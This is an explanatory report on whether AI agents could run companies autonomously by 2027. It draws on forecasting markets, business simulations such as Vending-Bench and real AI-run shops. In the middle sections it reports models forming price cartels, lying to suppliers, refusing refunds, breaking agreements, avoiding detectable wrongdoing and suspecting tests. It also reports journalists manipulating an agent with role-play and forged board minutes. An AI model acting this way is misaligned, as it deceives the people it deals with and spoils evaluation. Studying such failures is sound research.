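Medvi, an online seller of weight-loss drugs, seems to be the nearest thing to a success so far. The New York Times reported that it was on track for $1.8 billion in sales in 2026. The economist Tyler Cowen then declared Altman's forecast fulfilled in *Sam Altman's prediction has come through* (Marginal Revolution, April 2026). According to the newsletter Savvy Monk, Altman wrote in an email that he appeared to have won the bet. But Medvi had two people by then, the founder and his brother, and the $1.8 billion was projected sales, not a valuation. Cowen joked that he would count two people if they were closely related. Amodei's forecast has less than four weeks left, and Medvi doesn't fulfil it as worded.

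Even a clear success would be weak evidence for Clark's prediction, because the one remaining person can make every important decision. Cowen's verdict is nonetheless a useful warning about how people will score the prediction, because someone will probably announce the first autonomous company too early, while its founder is still in charge.

### Odds on forecasting sites

Nobody seems to have opened a public forecasting question on Clark's exact prediction, but there are several related questions on Metaculus, a site that combines volunteers' forecasts, and Manifold, where people bet play money.

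Metaculus' *Will AI successfully act on the instruction, “Go make $1 million…”* (2024) adds a deadline to Suleyman's test. The AI must make the money on a retail web platform "in a few months", and must do so before 2030. Another Metaculus question, will_aldred's *When will the first company with a market cap above the given figures…* (2024), is about companies "openly run by an AI CEO". Manifold's *Will there be a billion-dollar company with only one person by 2040?* counts only companies whose shares are listed in New York.

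| Question | Forecast | Date of forecast | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman's test, before 2030 | 17.8% | 2025 | 58 |
| First $1 billion company openly run by an AI chief executive | August 2050 (median) | Autumn 2025 | 18 |
| Listed one-person billion-dollar company, before 2040 | 37% | April 2025 | 39 |

These figures are weak evidence. They predate the events of 2026, few people contributed to them, and the displayed range for Suleyman's test runs from 8% to 61%. The question about AI chief executives also requires much more than Clark's prediction does. To qualify, a company with $10 million in yearly revenue would have to be worth $1 billion, or 100 times its sales, and it would have to give the AI the title of chief executive as well as the job.

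Manifold's market *What will be the first one-person company to reach a $1 billion valuation?* had only two traders in June 2026, so its odds mean almost nothing. Its rules are more useful, because they exclude companies that use contractors in place of employees. Anyone who judges Clark's prediction will need a similar rule, or a company could count as autonomous by moving its staff to an agency.

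Manifold's question *Will an AI autonomously earn more than $10,000 not through financial trading…* comes closest to the strict reading. The AI starts with an internet connection and at most $100, and nobody may intervene directly after that. One trader asked whether it would count if 100 AIs placed sports bets and one of them won $10,000, and was told no, because enough agents acting at random will always produce a winner. This matters for the argument that many attempts make a success likely, since some of the successes would be lucky. But luck can help a company less than a gambler, because a single bet can win $10,000, while $10 million in sales of cheap goods takes hundreds of thousands of separate purchases.

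### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent results in forecasting tournaments. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), so they gave their answers some thought. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. At first sight, these dates are hard to reconcile with AI running companies by itself in 2027.

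But the institute's definition of AGI is very demanding. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour, and more than half of the panel must agree that it exists. The dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Combining the figures gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

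Running a company autonomously requires much less than this definition of AGI. An AI that beat nearly every accountant and programmer but was a mediocre psychotherapist wouldn't meet the definition, but it might run a software business well. It also wouldn't need to beat the 90th percentile at anything, since plenty of average shopkeepers make a living. And the company can choose a market that suits it, while the definition covers all markets. So Clark's 2027 prediction and the panel's 2050 forecast could both be right.

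The panel's forecasts may also be too slow. Its experts' median forecast for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, and Naam's higher figure for the same model already exceeds the forecast. The median expert gave a 50% chance of reaching 8 hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028. If the horizon has kept doubling every four months, it passed 8 hours in autumn 2026. The panel could still be right about psychotherapists even if it is wrong about software tasks.

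The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of economists that is closer to Clark's subject. The economists gave a 47% probability to a scenario for 2030 in which AI can manage complex business roles, complete five-day coding tasks and run semi-autonomous research laboratories. Their probability for AI at least this capable was presumably higher, because the survey also included a scenario of faster progress. However, managing a role is less than running a company, and 2030 is at least two years after Clark's date.

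### Clark's record

Clark made one very good early bet on AI. In August 2016 he told a colleague that he had left his job as a reporter at Bloomberg because AI mattered more than anything else, according to 凤凰网's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026), a Chinese profile of him. He was right about the direction of events, but that is easier than getting the year right, and most of his dated forecasts are too recent to score.

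In March 2025, Clark told Politico that Anthropic expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually, navigate every interface, reason autonomously over complex tasks for extended periods, and operate drones or robots. The programmer Simon Willison, who quoted these details in *Politico: 5 Questions for Jack Clark*, took the forecast more seriously than most such statements because of Clark's newsletter. Nobody can score it yet because the deadline is a few months away. The intellectual part looks strongest, especially in mathematics. The part about interfaces looks weaker, since agents in the Center for AI Safety's freelance tests struggled with professional software.

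Clark gave Cowen a fairly cautious view of the economy that same month, predicting growth of 3 to 5% in Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025). Some enthusiasts predicted 20 to 30%. It is too early to score that forecast as well. Since then, his tone seems to have changed more than his growth figures. In October 2026 he told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's annual meetings that "The singularity is here", and he described a scenario in which the US economy grows from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026). That is about 9% a year, still less than half the growth rate he rejected in 2025. Anthropic's economists had modelled the scenario as an extreme case, not a forecast.

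Clark's remarks to Cowen about selling are more relevant to this prediction. When Cowen asked which desk work AI would affect last, Clark suggested certain types of sales. He said "We don't send Claude to sell Claude, yet," and explained that people want to do business with other people. He imagined human proxies making deals for large automated organisations. Such a company would fail the strict reading, and would meet the middle one only if the proxies merely carried out the AI's decisions. Fourteen months later he predicted autonomous companies without mentioning this obstacle. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been thinking of cheap products sold online, where nobody negotiates.

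In May 2026 Clark gave odds of about 60% (reluctantly, according to Winsome Marketing's *Jack Clark*) that AI would build its own successor by the end of 2028. That forecast can't be scored for another two years, but it hints at how confident he was about autonomous companies. In the Oxford lecture he listed both predictions without odds. If he was only about 60% confident that AI would build its successor, he may also have meant little more than "probably" when he made the prediction about companies.

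Of the lecture's predictions, only those for November 2026 have reached their date. One was that AI would be good enough at biology to be "highly relevant" both to science and to the risk of bioweapons. This is probably true, but the wording is so loose that the prediction could hardly have been wrong. Another was that AI systems would autonomously manage some chunks of Clark's life, which only he can check. Neither is much evidence of how accurate he is when he names a date and an amount of money.

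### Support, criticism and self-interest

Few people seem to have responded to the company prediction itself, and press headlines focused on the Nobel Prize. The closest thing to support comes from writers who reached similar conclusions without referring to Clark's prediction.

Frey, a futurist, goes much further than Clark and predicts a trillion-dollar company with no employees. His main reason is that AI is taking over one department after another, including sales, coding, customer service and accounting. Much of his evidence is the high valuations of firms that sell AI tools for this work, which reflect investors' hopes. Even if AI ran every department, someone or something would still have to decide what they should all be doing.

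*Beware of the billion dollar business with zero employees*, an article from the business school IMD, gives the better example of DoorDash, a delivery company with 23,700 employees and eight million drivers who are not employees. On platforms of this kind, software already hires, evaluates, pays and dismisses such workers. This makes the middle reading more plausible because it shows that very many people will take instructions from software. But DoorDash still needs its employees for everything else.

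Willison's complaint about the 2025 forecast applies here too. He tends to ignore claims about the future with this much hype, particularly from AI laboratories that are raising money and trying to influence policy. That is a sensible default, though even a self-interested forecast should move an estimate slightly. Suppose an insider would predict autonomous companies 80% of the time if they were coming and 60% if they weren't. Hearing the prediction should then raise a 20% estimate to 25%. Three more insiders making the same prediction wouldn't add much, since these executives share incentives and talk to one another, and Amodei and Clark work for the same company.

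Insiders like Clark see new models before release and watch their own staff use them, so he is worth listening to on whether AI will soon design its successor. He knows much less about whether customers will buy posters from a company with no human staff. Anthropic may have useful data on customers whose agents run with little supervision, but Clark cited none in the lecture. His admission that Anthropic sent people to sell Claude is arguably better evidence than his prediction, because he had a commercial reason to say the opposite.

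Forecasters without a company to promote also make large mistakes, sometimes by forecasting too low. One who writes at Planned Obsolescence recorded predictions for 2025 in December 2024 and later scored them. The predictions were somewhat too high on benchmark scores and much too low on AI revenue.

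## Tests in simulated businesses

Researchers have also put AI agents in charge of simulated businesses. These tests are closer to Clark's prediction than coding benchmarks are, because the agent makes every operating decision and is usually scored in money. In the best known test, Vending-Bench, an agent runs a single vending machine. Andon Labs, which tests AI models and lets them run real shops, published the first version in February 2025.

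Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) gives two reasons for building the benchmark. The first was that models were already very good at short tasks but tended to go wrong on long ones. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had speculated that they lacked the "long-term coherence" to work as remote colleagues. Each step in running a vending machine is easy, so an agent that fails probably does so because the job is long. The second reason was safety, because many scenarios in which AI becomes dangerous require it to acquire money or other resources on its own, and running a business directly tests whether it can.

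### How Vending-Bench works

In the current version, which Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes, the agent starts with $500 and a machine on a street in San Francisco. Its instructions tell it to make as much money as it can in a year and to expect no help. The work goes roughly like this:

1. The agent searches the internet for wholesalers and emails them to ask for prices. New emails arrive overnight.
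2. It negotiates, pays and waits for the goods to reach its storage space.
3. It moves goods from storage to the machine with a software tool and sets the prices.
4. The simulation calculates each day's sales from the prices, the day of the week, the season and the weather. Card payments arrive within a day, but the agent has to collect cash from the machine.
5. The agent pays $2 a day for the site. If it misses the fee for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early.

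The score is the bank balance at the end of the year. Unsold stock doesn't count, so a good agent sells it off in the last weeks.

Each product has a usual price and level of sales, and a price elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond to the price. Suppose people buy ten cans a day at $2 and each can costs the agent $1, so it makes $10 a day. If the elasticity is −1.5, a 10% price rise cuts sales by 15%, to 8.5 cans, and raises the daily profit by only 20 cents, to $10.20. Persuading the wholesaler to halve its price would raise the profit to $15. These numbers are invented, but they fit Andon Labs' finding that the best models keep working steadily all year and are good at finding cheap suppliers or bargaining with them.

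A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the model writes 60 to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a web summary of the test, the model can see only 69,000 tokens at a time, and older material drops out automatically. The year's output is therefore more than 850 times what the model can see at once. The model depends on the harness's tools for notes and reminders to remember, for example, in October a supplier it used in March.

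Backlund and Petersson found that some models usually made a profit, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or got stuck in "meltdown" loops, going off on a tangent and rarely recovering. These failures didn't cluster around the time the memory filled up, so memory doesn't seem to have been the main problem for the first models.

Vending-Bench 2 made the simulated world harsher, mainly because of what Andon Labs had learned from its real vending machines. Some suppliers quote absurd prices, or promise one thing and deliver another. Even the honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries run late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. GPT-5.1 did poorly because it trusted its suppliers too much, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.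 It paid one supplier that turned out to have closed, and it bought soda at $2.40 a can.

### Scores so far

The table lists models that led the single-player test, in which one agent trades without competitors. It also shows how each score compares with the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a good strategy would earn.

| When | Model | Average final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
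| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | just under $5,500 | 9% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | 13% |
| By June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 17% |
| By August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| By September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| By mid-November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 26% |

The latest figure comes from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item. Scores have roughly tripled in a year. The order of the top two models is uncertain because each score averages only a few runs, and the margin Andon Labs gives for GPT-6 Astra, about $1,100 either way, is larger than the gap between the two models' scores.

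A straight line through the record scores rises by $822 a month, according to Andon Labs. If that continued, the best model would reach about $26,000 by November 2027 and $63,000 by mid-2031. If scores tripled again, the best model would reach about $49,000 by November 2027. The straight line fits past scores well, but a year and a half of AI progress can often look straight or curved depending on the chart, so neither projection is very reliable.

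The line also includes only record-setting models, so progress looks smoother than it was. Several strong new models did worse than older ones. Claude Opus 4.8 earned much less than Opus 4.7, and Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes mistakes that Andon had previously seen in far weaker models. Compared with Opus 4.7, it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership", and accepted prices about twice as high. It also often left the machine mostly empty.

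Opus 4.8 may have done worse than Opus 4.7 partly because it thought too much. At its highest reasoning setting, it wrote about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, which filled its memory faster. It therefore had to condense its records more than twice as often, and presumably lost details each time. It did much better at a lower setting, though still worse than Opus 4.7. A sensible-looking choice in the harness, such as asking for more careful thought, can thus make a business worse, and an owner who leaves the company alone might not find out for months.

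Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, came only 12th, with $9,628. 新智元 reports that it recognized that it was in a test and remembered the paper about Vending-Bench, including how the simulation calculates sales. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were part of the test. It was partly right, since Andon Labs had programmed such events. It placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale discounts, and it paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the low score, because the model also bargained weakly and had trouble keeping track of things.

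Fable 5.2's score may therefore understate how well it would run a real machine, where it would have less reason to suspect a trick. A score could just as easily overstate a model's skill if the model remembers how the simulation works and uses that knowledge to set better prices.

Computing costs are less of an obstacle here than in AI research, where OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts the cost of a simulated year at $810 for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol, which earned 93% as much. Astra's computing cost was about 5% of what it gained. So a small shop with simple decisions can probably afford a very good model, if the agent doesn't need much more computing to deal with the real world.

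### Where the $63,000 comes from

Epoch AI describes the $63,000 as what a strong human strategy could earn, and concludes that the best models manage only a small fraction of skilled human performance. But the figure is a calculation, not the result of a person playing the game. Andon Labs made three assumptions:

- The player stocks the most profitable product that models found in the first runs, which was a family-size bag of Doritos.
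- The player bargains suppliers down to half price.
- The player uses the first 60 days of sales data to work out the best way to fill the machine.

On these assumptions, the machine makes $206 a day for the remaining 302 days, or $62,212. With the starting $500, the total is close to $63,000.

Andon Labs considers this estimate conservative, since the rules allow an agent to sell things much more valuable than crisps. That may be right, but the estimate depends heavily on the second assumption. Suppliers in version 2 bargain hard, and a person who got only 20% off would earn a good deal less. The assumed player also makes no expensive mistakes after day 60. Having a few shopkeepers play the game for a simulated year would be much more informative, though reading the thousands of messages would take them several weeks.

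The comparison is still a useful, rough measure of the room for improvement. In November 2025 the estimate was more than eleven times the best score, and a year later it was slightly less than four times the best score.

Even $63,000 is far below the $1 million in the press version of Clark's prediction, but the gap is weak evidence against the prediction, because one vending machine on one street can serve only a limited number of people, however well the agent runs it. Vending-Bench measures whether an agent can run a small business competently for a long time. It gives the agent no way to open a second machine or move into a bigger market.

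### Competition between agents

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and agree on prices, but each is scored separately. Customers almost always buy the cheapest option, so price wars are common.

Arena scores depend on the opponents, so they aren't directly comparable with scores from running a machine alone. News reports sometimes confuse the two. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives $11,182 as Claude Opus 5's average in a contest against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, but that is its score from running a machine alone.

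In September 2026, Andon Labs tested three new models in six solo runs each and in four Arena games in which all three competed.

| Model | Alone | In the Arena | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

All three earned less with just two rivals nearby, so a score from an agent tested without rivals will overstate its earnings if many owners set up similar shops. Real rivals also include established companies that know the market, and the Arena doesn't simulate them.

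### Cartels and lies

Agents often earned money in ways that would get a real business into trouble. In an early example, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel with its three competitors in the Arena, and the price of bottled water rose to $3, Futurism reports. It also steered rivals towards expensive suppliers and later denied it. When it ran a machine alone, it falsely told one supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, and got a 40% discount, according to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models. It also avoided paying refunds, and counted this among its successful strategies in its review of the year.

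Opus 4.8 behaved better. Andon Labs found no lies or attempts to gain power over competitors, but the model still joined cartels and in one case raised its prices for the main drinks by about 34%. When it did turn down an unethical deal, the reason seemed to be the risk of being caught. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, more often gave ethical reasons.

Claude Fable 5 was a partial step back. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in five Arena games it was the only model to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted these proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Because five games is a small sample, Andon Labs ran 24 more in other, internal business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs, and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12.

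With so few runs, that difference could be luck, even though it looks big. If the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear about 10% of the time. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to collude. But the number of emails doesn't fully explain the gap, because the share of Fable 5's emails that concerned coordination was also more than double the share for Opus 4.8.

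Fable 5's reasoning is perhaps more worrying than the count. In one run it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered presenting a pricing agreement as "market stabilization". It refused when Andon Labs tried to get it to commit insurance fraud. Andon Labs tentatively suggests that the model avoided actions that were easy to detect more than those that were most harmful.

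Later models don't show a steady improvement. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games and often cheated its partners. Vending Times counts 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5.5 turned down collusion about thirty times and never took part, but it still lied to suppliers and refused refunds.

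Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's memory when it wrote the email, or if its reasoning shows that it invented the number. This rule is sensible because models also misremember prices by accident. By this standard, Opus 5.5 lied when it took the prices it had paid, lowered them all by about a fifth, and told a new supplier that its old one had charged roughly those amounts. In another run, it asked for a discount and didn't get it, then told a new supplier that the discounted price was what it currently paid. The new supplier matched that price.

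OpenAI's models showed the opposite pattern. GPT-6 Astra never lied, while GPT-6 Sol invented a rival quote, kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for, and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. An autonomous company could therefore treat people quite differently after its owner switched to a cheaper or newer model, even if the instructions stayed the same.

It isn't clear how much of this would happen outside a simulation. Fable 5 once reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customer was only part of the simulation. A model has less reason to be honest if it thinks nobody is real, so it might behave better with real customers. But a model that suspects a test might behave unusually well to impress whoever reads the results, and then it would behave worse in a real shop.

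Dishonesty doesn't seem necessary for a high score, since the scrupulous GPT-6 Astra earned more than GPT-6 Sol. But dishonesty probably pays better in the simulation than in reality. A real customer who can't get a refund may complain to the bank or leave a bad review, and real suppliers stop dealing with buyers who cheat them. An agent that saves a few hundred dollars by ignoring complaints could lose its account with the online marketplace that brings in all its customers.

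### Amusement parks, online shops and start-ups

Skyfall, an AI company that also acquires real businesses for agents to run, built a simulation that people also played. In *Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)* (2025), the player builds and manages a small amusement park and tries to increase its value. The player has to plan the use of space as well as manage money, because the layout of the paths matters.

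The AI agents had a detailed guide to the rules and could practise in a sandbox mode before the real test. After each move, they could write down a lesson that would also apply in a park with different paths. People still outperformed them by a factor of 6.5 on the easy setting and 9.8 on the medium one. The agents had trouble planning far ahead and learning from a small amount of experience.

This is better evidence of how people perform than Andon's $63,000 estimate, because real players produced the scores. But it covers models from late 2025. Since then, the gap between the best model and Andon's estimate has shrunk by about two-thirds, and the gap in amusement parks may have shrunk too. It would be surprising if that gap had closed, since the agents did worse relative to people on the harder setting, and a real company is harder to run than a park on either setting.

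Researchers built many more business simulations in 2026. *AutoVend* (2026), which tests agents on vending operations, lists several:

- Merchant-Bench and StoreBench each simulate one online store.
- Business Arena simulates a shop that sells across borders.
- E-Commerce Bench gives the agent up to four online stores with a shared warehouse.
- RetailBench simulates a supermarket.

The online stores are the most relevant to Clark's prediction, because an online seller needs little physical work and can grow without opening new sites. *AutoVend* itself is useful because it measures how agents' performance changes with the size of the operation, while Vending-Bench has only one machine. An agent that runs one site well might lose track of stock at fifty sites, and a company with $10 million in yearly sales would face some form of that problem.

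AutoVend also makes the fair criticism that tests reporting only the final balance don't show why an agent succeeded or failed. Two agents can both finish with $9,000, one because it bargained badly all year and the other because it lost $6,000 to a single fraud. In a real shop, the first would probably earn a modest living, while the second might go bankrupt, depending on when the fraud came. Business Arena tries to deal with this by tracing gains and losses to particular actions, and E-Commerce Bench scores different parts of the job separately.

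Other tests concern management more than shopkeeping. *CEO-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can "play the long game", and it cites YC-Bench, a similar test of long-term planning and consistent execution. The time-horizon figures suggest that agents will still lack these abilities for year-long work in 2027. Management tests should therefore be a better guide to Clark's prediction than another vending-machine test, provided that their simulated markets resemble real ones.

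### From simulated money to real sales

Neither Vending-Bench nor the Remote Labor Index tests whether an AI can find customers, which is Vending-Bench's most important omission. Its vending machine already stands on a street where people want snacks, and they buy if the price is reasonable. The amusement parks and simulated shops share this problem to some extent, because a designer has to decide in advance what customers want.

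The agent's work is also much easier in the simulation than in a real business. Goods move from storage to the machine when the agent calls a tool, so nobody has to carry boxes. The bank account is already open and the card reader works. Simulated customers don't make strange requests either, whereas an earlier Claude model that ran a real kiosk at the Wall Street Journal ordered a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, Futurism reports.

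Vending-Bench is probably harder than reality in a few ways. An investor could give a real agent far more than $500, and a better harness could give it a larger memory and a second agent to check its payments. Many real wholesalers also publish their prices and deliver what they promise, so a well-funded company in a quiet market might find its suppliers easier to deal with than the simulated ones.

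So far, scores in these simulations have not been a good guide to whether agents can start real businesses. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google come up with their own businesses and try to make a profit from real customers. The 15 businesses listed include a service for printing funeral programmes and one with a Santa theme. Ten had made no sales, and the other five had made 12 between them. All 15 had lost money, $2,742 in total.

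The comparison isn't entirely fair, because new businesses run by people also often lose money at first, and if these shops are only weeks old, their sales may still grow. The losses are small, averaging about $183 per business, so the agents were at least not reckless. But the results are what one would expect if the agents can run a shop that already has customers but can't yet find customers for a new one.

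The real results don't match the simulated rankings very well either. OpenAI's newest models beat Anthropic's on Vending-Bench 2, but Santa Picked Up, from an Anthropic model, tied for the most sales with four, while OpenAI's Exhibit Volume, Shack Atlas and Jolly Take had none. These numbers are so small that one customer making several purchases could have reversed the order.

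## Real shops and a café run by AI as experiments

Since early 2025, Andon Labs has also let AI agents run real businesses, first vending machines in offices, then a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The vending machines at Anthropic eventually made a profit. The shop and the café, which have to pay rent and wages, were losing money according to the latest published figures.

### Project Vend

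The first machine was a small refrigerator in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. An agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed it for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* explains that Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace chat program. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose email tool couldn't send real emails. This phase therefore tested how Claudius dealt with customers much better than how it dealt with suppliers.

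Claudius lost money, mostly by being too generous. Its biggest loss came from selling metal cubes, which had become a craze among the staff, for less than it had paid. When someone offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. One customer asked why it gave Anthropic employees 25% off when nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

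It also made things up. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. On 31 March 2025 it described a conversation with an invented Andon employee called Sarah, and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next morning it said it would wear a blue blazer to deliver goods. When staff pointed out that it had no body, it tried to email Anthropic's security team, then invented a meeting at which security had explained it all as an April Fool's joke. After that it went back to normal. Anthropic never worked out what had set the episode off.

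Anthropic's report on the second phase, *Project Vend* (2025), describes a much better business, in which weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic switched to newer models, first Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, and improved the harness. Claudius could now look up customers' past orders, see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. It also opened a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London.

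One of the most effective changes was a procedure that required Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The prices it quoted went up and the delivery times got longer, but both were realistic. Some of the improvement came about because Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of haggling with it.

Anthropic also added a supervising agent, Seymour Cash, which was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It approved about eight lenient requests for every one it refused. On some nights the two agents chatted for hours about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the business made money in spite of Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Other AI checkers have the same problem. A third agent with a separate job, designing T-shirts and other merchandise, worked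 better.

These were tiny businesses. In one message, Cash set a sales target of $15,000 for the quarter and misstated the remaining gap by $64. That target equals $60,000 a year, or 6% of the $1 million threshold in the press version of Clark's prediction. The machines stood in offices full of potential customers, and Anthropic's account doesn't mention rent.

### The Wall Street Journal's machine

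In mid-November 2025 Anthropic let the Wall Street Journal's newsroom try Claudius for three weeks. The Greek news outlet To Vima carries the resulting article by the Journal's Joanna Stern, who stocked the machine herself. The first version used the old Sonnet 3.7, and nearly 70 journalists could negotiate with it on Slack.

One reporter spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it made everything free for what was meant to be a single day. A colleague then falsely told it that company rules banned charging for goods, and it cut all prices to zero. Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them away. By then it had lost more than $1,000.

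The second version used Sonnet 4.5 and had Seymour Cash in charge. It held out for a while, until the first reporter produced a forged document that gave the business's purpose as bringing joy to the newsroom, along with minutes of a board meeting that had suspended Cash's powers. Cash discussed this with Claudius and accepted the suspension, and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon suggested that the agent might have lost track of its goals because its memory was full. Anthropic also said that this model had fewer guardrails than the ones its customers use.

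The trial makes the agents look worse than ordinary trade would, because the journalists were trying to break the machine and had nothing to lose. But a company with tens of thousands of customers would also attract some fraudsters, who would have more to gain than the journalists did. Checkout software that refuses any price below cost may be a better defence than a smarter model, since it would have made the forged minutes largely useless, however convincing they were. The owner can add this rule during set-up, so it wouldn't make the business less autonomous, though the agent would need another way to clear old stock.

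Claude has also represented both sides in trades with real money. *Andon Labs lance Pion, une plateforme permettant de gérer des entreprises*, a French article, describes a marketplace that Anthropic ran for 69 of its employees in April 2026. Claude negotiated 186 deals for them without human intervention, worth $4,000 in total, or about $22 each. Anthropic ran four versions of the marketplace and found large differences in how well the agents did, which the participants couldn't detect. A company's owner might therefore not notice that an agent negotiates poorly.

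### Andon Market

Andon Market opened on 10 April 2026 in Cow Hollow, an expensive district of San Francisco. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article that draws on the New York Times, reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and put $100,000 in an account. It gave a bank card to an agent called Luna, with instructions to run the shop at a profit. Luna started out on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Andon plans to try new models as they come out.

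Luna did much of the preparation that simulations leave out. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna found contractors on Yelp, advertised jobs on several websites, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers. It didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI, and once explained that this would probably put off good ones. When one applicant apologised for not being able to see Luna's face because the camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face, according to bzh.life, a Ukrainian site that retells a Bloomberg report.

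The shop sells books, games, soap and many candles, which Luna kept ordering. Luna bought 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet and then put them on sale. Spider's Web also reports that mistakes in the staff rota closed the shop for several days. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) accuses Luna of unequal pay. Spider's Web gives wages of $22 to $24 an hour, so the gap was probably no more than $2, and with so few workers it is hard to tell whether sex was a factor.

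In August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but forgot it, Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026) explains that the staff handbook had dropped out of Luna's working memory. A human manager might well have acted sooner. A better harness could fix this fairly easily, for example by checking each late arrival against the handbook.

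The shop has lost money throughout. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that two weeks after the opening, Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. bzh.life puts the loss by late April at about $13,000, but Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* gives that figure as the amount Luna had spent. The two differ because a new shop still owns most of the stock it has bought. In May, Observer reported Luna's own estimates of about $14,300 in monthly costs and $6,000 to $8,000 in monthly revenue.

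By September, $60,000 of the $100,000 was left, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The reporter visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers. At the average rate of those five months, the remaining money would run out around the end of April 2027, two years before the lease ends.

### What the shop would have to sell

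A rough calculation shows how far the shop is from breaking even. It assumes that one clerk is on duty whenever the shop is open, which is 56 hours a week according to Andon Market's website.

| Monthly cost | Amount | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $7,500 | Reported |
| One clerk, 56 hours a week at $23 an hour | $5,580 | Published opening hours, middle of the reported wage range |
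| Payroll taxes and insurance | $560 | Assumed to be 10% of wages |
| Electricity, card fees, AI and everything else | $1,000 | Assumed |
| Total | $14,640 | |

The shop also has to pay for the goods it sells. If they cost half their retail price, which is another assumption, each dollar of sales leaves 50 cents for the costs in the table. The shop then needs $29,280 in sales a month, or about $960 a day. If the goods cost 40% of the retail price, it needs about $800 a day, and if they cost 60%, about $1,200.

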